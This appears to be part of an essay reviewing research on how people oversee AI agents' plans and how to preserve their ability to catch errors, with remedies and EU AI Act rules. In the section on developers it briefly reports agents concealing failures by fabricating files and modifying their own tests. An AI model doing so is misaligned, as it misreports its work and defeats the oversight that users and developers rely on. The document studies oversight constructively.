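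In one of the four cases, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route that went east, between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the forecast as certain, although summer storms in Texas are changeable and these two could have grown together. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose this route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who got the suggestion automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be chance.

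Nine of the ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction before choosing, so at least three of the four who accepted the bad route had looked at an alternative. Several of them rejected a western route solely because it had moderate turbulence towards the end, then went back to the computer's route without examining its storms as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route, as did the pilot who had sketched the bad route himself.

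These pilots evidently knew enough to recognise the better route, but didn't use that knowledge when choosing. An earlier case suggests why. The pilots who sketched had to build their route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where it turned near a storm. Six of the ten then kept further from the storm in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed closer to the storm, often after looking only at a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable that time. Layton and colleagues admit that they too overlooked the uncertainty in this case when they designed the experiment.

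This suggests revising the premise, because actually planning may matter more than being able to plan. The work of planning makes people look at the places where a plan could fail, and a pilot who has kept the skill but only reviews finished routes doesn't get that benefit. The pilots' performance also had no apparent relation to their flying experience, which counts a little against the premise. But they were all experts, so the study can't show how novices would have done.

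The computer also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes flew south around a storm, into headwinds that added eight minutes and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who had more help from the computer, 19 went north.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the traveller's situation. In it, 248 people were given six simulated errands, such as booking flights or paying off a credit card. An agent wrote a plan for each errand and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is too old for its error rate to be a guide to current agents, but people's reactions to a plausible plan have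 probably changed less.

Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted their trust as *calibrated* if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across the groups, 75% to 97% got this right for the good plans, but only 3% to 27% for the flawed ones. The overall average was about 50%, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan. People who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the good and flawed ones equally often, about 13% of the time, so their doubts apparently had nothing to do with the flaws.

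The measure is a little harsh, because trusting a flawed plan was not always unreasonable. One flawed plan still produced the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked without human involvement. But another, for two currency trades, never worked unless somebody edited it, and 80% to 89% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it anyway. The agent could carry out only one action for each main step of a plan, and this plan put both trades in the same step, so one of them never happened.

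Knowing how to exchange money would not have helped people spot that flaw. They had to remember how the agent turned steps into actions, which a tutorial had explained. This somewhat supports the idea, raised against the fourth premise, that reading agents' plans is a separate skill. Few people acquired it from one tutorial. Even among those who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% got both trades done correctly. Editing also made the good plans worse. In a simple task about setting an alarm, people who could edit the plan got the right result about 78% of the time, compared with 92% for those who couldn't.

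In a task involving a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was good, but when carrying it out the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Spotting this error requires only comparing two pieces of text, not planning skill. Yet fewer than a quarter of the people who could check each action ended up with a correct trip, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. Some may have seen the problem but failed to get the agent to fix it.

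So people missed errors that take no planning skill to catch. Many may not have looked hard. They earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The study didn't measure how well the participants could plan. To test the premise directly, researchers could have people plan a trip unaided, then show them plans containing all four kinds of error. If the premise is right, the better planners should catch more missing steps and bad assumptions, but not many more broken constraints.

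### Wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did measure reasoning ability, but with puzzles instead of plans. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the tempting wrong answer to some puzzles.

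In the first of three experiments, people without a chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those who had one got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions and followed about 80% of the wrong advice it gave them. Having the chatbot also made them more confident.

A rough calculation can separate how often these people lacked the ability to spot the error from how often they had it but didn't use it. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it got 14 fewer questions right out of 100 than people without it. They had consulted it on 53 of those 100. If consulting it explains the whole loss, then in about 27 of every 100 consultations they got a question wrong that they would have got right alone. They accepted the wrong answer in 80 of every 100 consultations, so in about a third of those cases they failed to use an ability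 they had. In the other two-thirds they would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer.

The third experiment supports this. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, though they still followed most of it. Neither the money nor the feedback would have taught them how to solve the next question, so much of the improvement must have come from checking more. The feedback also revealed that the chatbot was unreliable, and because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, we can't tell from this experiment which one helped.

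In the three experiments combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) had 63% lower odds of accepting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. In the second experiment, though, the scores didn't predict whether people followed the chatbot. Trust in AI had a stronger influence, with a one standard deviation increase raising the odds of accepting a wrong answer more than fourfold.

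These puzzles are close to the best case for the premise, because the main way to recognise a wrong answer is to solve the puzzle. Even here, a good part of the failure came from neglect. Some of that neglect was sensible, since people used to chatbots being right had no reason at first to suspect this one. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that accepting an AI's answer isn't bad in itself and that the important thing is to know when it helps.

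### What developers check

Many software developers who oversee agents at work do it by reading the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Mitchell and colleagues draw on this study for their point about treating the plan as a faithful proxy for what the agent will do. Developers who took this shortcut checked the plan carefully but skipped much of what came after. The interviewees rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks.

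This shortcut works only if agents stick to their plans, and often they don't. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents frequently departed from the plans they had been given. Good plans helped the agents, while poor ones led to worse results than having no plan. Reviewing the plan is therefore worthwhile, but even a skilled planner can't tell from the plan what the agent then did. The agent's own report may not help either, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

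Another shortcut was to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Testing is the strongest argument against the idea that catching errors requires the ability to plan, because a failed test exposes an error to someone who couldn't have written the code. But someone has to choose the tests, and a person who doesn't know that a step is missing from the plan won't think to test for it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) adds that agents may modify their own tests.

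Other agents can also show people where to look. Some of the developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. This takes less skill than finding the gaps unaided, though someone still has to decide which agent is right. If the agents share a bad assumption, they won't disagree about it. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees was more confident in a result when two agents agreed on it, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

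Developers also tended to trust the agent where they knew least. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and recalled, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". They may still have been unable to recognise a subtle error, and the feature's apparent success doesn't show otherwise. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a main concern, more than named any other, and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code.

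Experienced developers seem to use their planning skill to oversee agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, found that they control agents through planning and active supervision, even if they don't always read the code. Neither the observations nor the survey compared people with and without planning skill, so the findings don't show that people without it would catch fewer errors.

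### Approvals and interruptions

Usage data can roughly show whether people look at what they approve. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it acts. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests, and it takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. It has now made an automatic check the default for many users instead. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour this conclusion, since business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more finished changes.

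If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve 97% of them, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that people aren't looking. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be better evidence. Still, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He also points out that the automatic check would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

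People change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic report, new Claude Code users, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in around 9%. New users let the agent run for a whole session without approving each action about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and this share rises with experience.

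Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the simple explanation that people gradually stop paying attention. But users who approve fewer actions in advance have more left to interrupt, and those who got on badly with the agent may have given up before they became experienced. An interruption also doesn't always mean the user caught an error, because they may just be adding a detail. Without a count of the errors that users let through, the figures give some evidence about whether users are watching the agent, but almost none about whether they can recognise its errors.

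The amount of work to check is growing too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. A careful reviewer who reads as much code as before would now check only a small fraction of that output.

### Counting the errors that get through

Looking and recognising combine with the agent's own reliability in a simple formula:

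missed errors = flawed plans × (1 − share examined × share recognised)

The share examined is the proportion of flawed plans that the overseer reads properly. The share recognised is the proportion of those in which the overseer spots the flaw. The formula assumes that an overseer who spots a flaw stops or corrects the plan.

A user's oversight can get worse even as fewer errors get through. Suppose an agent makes 100 plans and 10 are flawed. The user examines 80% of the plans and recognises 75% of the flawed ones among them, so on average the user catches six flawed plans and misses four. A few years later, a better agent produces only three flawed plans in 100. The user now examines 40% of the plans and recognises half of the flawed ones among them, so the user catches only 20% of the flawed plans, down from 60%, but misses 2.4 on average.

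The third premise is about the share of examined flaws that the user recognises. In the first situation, if the user's skill declined and they recognised only half of the flaws they examined, they would miss six errors instead of four. If they kept the skill but examined only 40% of the flawed plans, they would miss seven. Skill makes very little difference when people examine few of the flawed plans. For someone who examines a tenth of them, raising the share recognised from 50% to 75% would reduce the missed errors only from 9.5 to 9.25.

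Missed errors fall from 4 to 2.4 per 100 plans, but the total could still rise, because people who have a better agent will probably give it more to do. At 200 plans they would miss 4.8 errors, compared with 4 at 100 plans before.

More severe errors can also reverse the improvement. Better agents may eliminate the obvious mistakes first, leaving those that are hard to see, and people trust better agents with more important matters. If the four errors used to cost $50 each, and the remaining 2.4 cost $500 each because the agent now books family holidays as well as single nights, the total rises from $200 to $1,200. A two-thirds increase in the average cost would be enough to cancel the improvement.

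A million users of the same agent may also all get the same error at once, whereas people who plan their own trips make different mistakes on different days. An average of 2.4 missed errors per 100 plans could mean a few spoiled weekends every day, or months without trouble followed by an evening when thousands of travellers arrive after the last connection has left, in a small town with rooms for only a few of them.

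When many users encounter the same error, more people have a chance to catch it, and one report may be enough to get it fixed for everyone. If 20 users each have an independent 20% chance of spotting it, the chance that they all miss it is only about 1%. But if they all learned to plan trips with the same agent, or all read the same tidy summary, they will probably miss the same errors.

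## Ways to keep users able to catch errors

A user may approve a bad plan because she has lost the skill to recognise one, because she is tired after reading dozens of plans that day, or because she didn't bother to check. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others, as when a break restores a user's attention but not her ability to plan.

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies for people who oversee agents, in six groups. *Strategic friction* makes users think before the agent continues. *Decision design* saves their attention, for example by batching related actions for approval. *Behavioural monitoring* checks how well people are overseeing, perhaps by recording whether they approve long plans as quickly as short ones. The other groups are training, scheduling and *role design*, which includes choosing overseers who know the work and gain nothing from an approval.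 Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies, most of which come from research on other kinds of automation.

The table covers the six measures that bear most directly on planning.

| Measure | Mainly improves | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help that fades | Beginners' skill | Clinics and special education | Slower work at first |
| Regular work without the agent | Experienced users' skill | Mostly aviation | Time |
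| Writing down one's own criteria first | Effort | Research on other kinds of AI advice | A few minutes per plan |
| Questions about the plan | Effort | An experiment on AI plans, with mixed results | Annoyance |
| Planted errors | Attention and effort | Airport screening | Preparation, and a risk of surveillance |
| Breaks and rotation | Attention | Research on fatigue | Staff time |

### Help that fades

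Teachers use fading to wean learners off prompts. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose something similar for workplaces in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They point out that junior staff often become experts by repeating narrow tasks, and that employers are most likely to hand these same tasks to agents first. They suggest a system that tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks slightly beyond that person's current ability. The agent would do part of the work and supply templates, then withdraw this support as the junior improved.

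An agent that teaches planning could start by showing a beginner a complete plan and the reasons for it. Later it could leave gaps for the beginner to fill, and eventually only comment on plans the beginner writes.

Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their proposal. The nearest evidence is the experiment with Turkish school pupils, in which giving hints instead of answers seemed to prevent the harm to learning, but those hints did not fade. The experiment also shows that fading is hard to get right, because the pupils' scores with help overstated what they had learned. An agent that relied on such scores would often withdraw its support too early, so somebody has to test the learner without help.

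### Regular work without the agent

People who can already plan need to keep using the skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Tomašev and colleagues propose making this part of how work is assigned, by occasionally giving people tasks that would otherwise go to an agent. They call these tasks "minor inefficiencies" and hope this will prevent a future where people can delegate work but can't judge the result. In 1983, Bainbridge suggested much the same for control rooms.

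An hour of practice once a month may be too little to keep up a recently learned skill. In the flight-planning experiment, students who practised with the slide rule every four weeks lost almost as much accuracy as those who used only the app, and far more than those who practised every two weeks. The four-week group was small and started with the highest scores, so its loss may be overstated. Experienced planners probably also need less practice than beginners.

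Doing some work unaided may not be enough either. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and if the AI caused their decline, this unaided work did not prevent it. However, they were not doing it as practice, and may have had little feedback on what they missed.

What users practise matters too. The airline pilots could still fly by hand but struggled to work out where they were and what had to happen next. Someone practising planning should therefore start from the goal and decide what it requires. Carrying out an agent's steps by hand would be easier to arrange, but it would give them little practice at making a plan.

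### Writing down criteria first

People who see an agent's answer before forming their own view tend to agree with it, a bias called *anchoring*. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own view first, which also gives them something to compare with the agent's answer later.

Users can write down what they want before asking an agent for a plan, then compare the plan with their notes. A traveller planning a weekend in Gangneung might write "quiet, near the sea, no more than ten minutes from the station by taxi". If every place on the agent's list is near a bus stop, her note about the taxi gives her a reason to ask why. Writing a whole plan takes much longer than the minute needed for a note but probably helps more, as sketching their own routes seemed to help the pilots near the storm. The pilots didn't then compare their sketches with a computer's route, so the experiment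 is only indirect evidence for this measure.

If the traveller gives the agent her list, she will probably get a better plan, but the list becomes less useful as a check because the agent will have tried to meet every condition on it. The remaining errors will mostly involve things she didn't think to write down. A beginner will leave out more of these than an expert, so writing criteria helps people use their skill but does not replace it.

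### Questions about the plan

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people stop and think before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people in Britain and the United States. The participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans were deliberately flawed. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

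Some participants had to choose a step and identify the AI's assumptions behind it. Others had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the "what if" question. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The assumptions question may have helped, the "what if" question may have done harm, or both. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, by which they mean accepting flawed work.

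A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of judging a plan correctly, compared with no question. People also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the result in the simple comparison. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis predicts wrong judgements, not correct ones. If so, it would be good evidence for the assumptions question. Until somebody checks this, the experiment doesn't show whether either question is better than none.

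The assumptions question also doesn't help users find missing steps, because it only applies to steps already in the plan. If the plan for a weekend away leaves out feeding the cat, the traveller can examine every step without noticing the omission. "What has to happen that isn't on this list?" would be a better question for that kind of error, though it takes more skill to answer.

People in the experiment could choose from an AI-written list of possible assumptions or type their own. A list makes the question easier to answer, but a model that leaves something out of a plan may also leave it out of the list.

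### Planted errors

Airport security officers search X-ray images of luggage for weapons that almost never appear. People are more likely to miss an item when it is rare, partly because they become less inclined to report one. Many airports therefore insert images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this makes threats seem more common and gives screeners regular feedback. It also measures what share of the planted threats each screener detects. Under EU rules, many airports give extra training to screeners who detect too few, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to screening.

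Screeners at the airport the researchers studied caught 88% of the planted threats. This doesn't show that planting threats improved their performance, since the researchers had no comparison with screeners who never saw a planted threat. The figure may also overstate the share of real threats they would catch, because screeners could learn to spot signs that an image is fake instead of learning to spot weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some of the threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

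Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output in the same way. If an overseer misses too many, an employer could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment provides some support for this, since payment and immediate feedback together made people reject more of the wrong advice. A planted error provides similar feedback, because the overseer soon finds out whether they caught it.

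Planting errors in plans to test users would take some care. The system must stop a planted error before it has any effect, even if the user approves it, so that the test doesn't, for example, book a real hotel for the wrong weekend. The errors should include missing steps and bad assumptions as well as wrong dates, because a test with only wrong dates would measure only whether users can compare numbers. Employers should also count false alarms, because a user who rejects every plan will catch every planted error.

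A user's score would also mean little until they had seen many planted errors. Someone who catches six out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. An airport can collect that many results fairly quickly, but a traveller who plans four trips a year won't. Planted errors therefore suit people who review plans for a living. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could also use to judge performance. That would give people a reason to get good at spotting planted errors in particular.

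### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between different tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Breaks and shifts help people who are tired. Only alternating between work with and without AI could maintain skill as well as attention, because it also gives people practice. Mitchell and colleagues present no trial of these measures with people who oversee agents.

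Someone who takes over halfway through a project doesn't know what the agent has already tried or why, so employers would do better to rotate overseers between projects than during them. This matters little for the traveller, who reviews only one plan.

### A weekly schedule

This invented schedule combines most of the measures. Suppose a manager's agent plans ten small projects a week, such as training days and office moves. Each would take her an hour to plan by hand, but she can review the agent's plan in ten minutes, so the agent saves her 500 minutes a week.

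| When | What happens | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | She writes two or three criteria for each of nine projects before the agent plans them | 18 |
| Tuesday | She plans the tenth project without the agent | 50 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | She reviews the nine plans in two batches and names an assumption behind each of the three most expensive | 9 |
| Before one of the reviews, unannounced | A colleague plants an error in one of the plans and reveals it before the plan goes ahead | 10 |
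| Friday | The colleague scores Tuesday's plan and discusses it with her | 15 |

The whole routine takes 102 minutes, about a fifth of the time that the agent saves.

Tuesday's plan measures her unaided performance. Before seeing it, the colleague lists what a plan of that kind should contain, then scores hers out of 100 against the list. The baseline is the average score of four plans she made before she started using the agent.

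Every four weeks, the colleague compares the average of her last four scores with this baseline. If the average has fallen by ten points or more, she writes the plans for her three most expensive projects herself for the next four weeks, and the agent only comments on them. The agent goes back to writing these plans when her average recovers.

Her scores will vary even if her skill stays the same. If single plans typically vary by about ten points (one standard deviation), chance alone will trigger the rule in about 8% of the comparisons, or roughly once a year. A false alarm would only lead to some extra practice, which is tolerable. The rule can also be slow to detect a real decline. If her skill fell by ten points, each comparison would have only a 50% chance of detecting it. She would also see about fifty planted errors in a year, enough for a rough second check on her skill.

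For beginners, the agent should instead reduce its help as their unaided scores rise, because reducing it when scores are low would leave them stuck. It could perhaps reduce help by one step whenever they average 80 over four plans.

### Objections to the measures

Many users dislike extra steps. Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the designs that best stopped people from following bad AI advice were often the ones participants found most frustrating. A company that adds such steps to its agent could lose customers to one that doesn't.

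Some users prefer to be asked questions, though. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed twelve people who had worked with both kinds of question and without any. Six preferred the question about assumptions, four preferred "what if", and only one preferred no questions. All twelve were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to mind the delay than someone trying to book a train before the price goes up.

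Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should carry out routine tasks without interruption but require a justification or a manual step when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Wood and Rebera's idea that judgement is a finite resource supports this approach, since a user who uses it up on train seats may have little left for the contract. But the approach only works if the agent or its designers know which cases are risky. An agent that dropped the inn because it was not on a bus route would probably have treated the search as routine.

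A stronger objection is that better tools will help users catch errors more than practice will. This is right for broken constraints. Software can check for them without the lapses that boredom causes in people, so it makes little sense to train people to do it. Automated checks can also compare a plan with a checklist, and a second agent can look for gaps. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks in their inventory, but argue that tools alone are not enough. Explanations can be wrong, people rarely read them closely, and no interface can make up for an overseer who is exhausted or unsuited to the job.

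Wood and Rebera accept that a machine may sometimes be the right overseer because it doesn't get tired. They argue that it can't fully replace people, because people notice what matters in a situation in ways that nobody can write down as rules. If anyone could, they say, developers would probably have built those rules into the system already. This argument is not very convincing for AI, which learns much that nobody has written down as rules, but it works better for the user's own wishes. A second agent may have more information about Gangneung than the traveller does, but it won't take into account that she is going there to get away from her family unless somebody tells it.

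Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety rules require oversight now, while some people's expectation that more reliable agents will make individual vigilance unnecessary relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. This is a reason to keep oversight today, but it doesn't show that practice will always be worth the time.

We can estimate this from the manager's schedule. Suppose practice raises the share of flaws she recognises from 50% to 75%. If the agent gets 10 plans in 100 wrong and she examines 80% of the flawed ones, she would catch two more errors per 100 plans. If a better agent gets three wrong and she examines only 40% of the flawed ones, she would catch 0.3 more. The agent makes about 470 plans a year for her, and her practice takes about 43 hours. Each additional error caught would take less than five hours of practice with the worse agent and about 31 hours with the better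 one.

Thirty-one hours is a lot of time to spend preventing a badly planned training day, but very little to spend preventing a mistake that would leave the whole office without a lease. As agents improve, it makes sense for users to stop practising the kinds of planning where errors are minor or easy to undo, and to keep practising the rest.

### People who need the aid permanently

Most of these measures work only if people can manage without the aid for a while. For someone like R.P., an agent-free day would mean missed medication and no lasting benefit. Planting errors could be worse. COACH's wrong prompts confused the man who followed them, and it would be wrong to confuse him deliberately.

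Someone who relies on a planning aid for life can still do part of the checking, because they are often the best judge of whether a plan serves what they want. A woman who can't organise a day out may still know that she would rather go to the sea than the museum. The aid should ask her which she prefers, in a form she can answer, and someone else should check the timetable. For people who know how to check a plan but forget to do it, a content-free cue (a reminder to pause that includes no details of the task) may be enough.

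Software can check the constraints. It can block any plan that schedules two medicines too close together or spends more than an agreed amount, and it can delay any action that is hard to undo until a second person has seen it. It should also make its own failures obvious, for example by sending a daily message to a carer, who would notice if the messages stopped.

A carer, relative or professional would then look for missing steps and bad assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues' advice on role design applies to this person, who needs to know the work and shouldn't benefit from approving it. A paid carer who saves an hour whenever the agent's plan is approved has a reason not to check it closely. The carer can also lose the skill. If a husband used to plan his wife's week and now lets an agent do it, he is the one who needs regular practice and should be given any planted errors.

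Having someone else check the plans takes away some of the independence that the aid was supposed to provide. A person who wanted to stop asking her husband for reminders may not want him to read all her plans. Limiting his review to medicines, large payments and travel would protect her from the most serious errors while keeping her other plans private.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

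- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to carry out. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

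These rules do not apply yet. Under an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help to select job applicants. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. This second group could include some planning aids for patients. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

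Little of this helps the traveller. The Act's definition of a deployer, as given in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, excludes anyone using an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. An agent that books weekends away is also unlikely to count as high-risk.

Even where Article 14 applies, it mostly concerns what the system must make possible. An overseer can have a stop button, know about overreliance and still not recognise that a plan is missing a step. The article does not itself require anyone to practise the work or to measure how many errors overseers catch. Under the amended Act, organisations must support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
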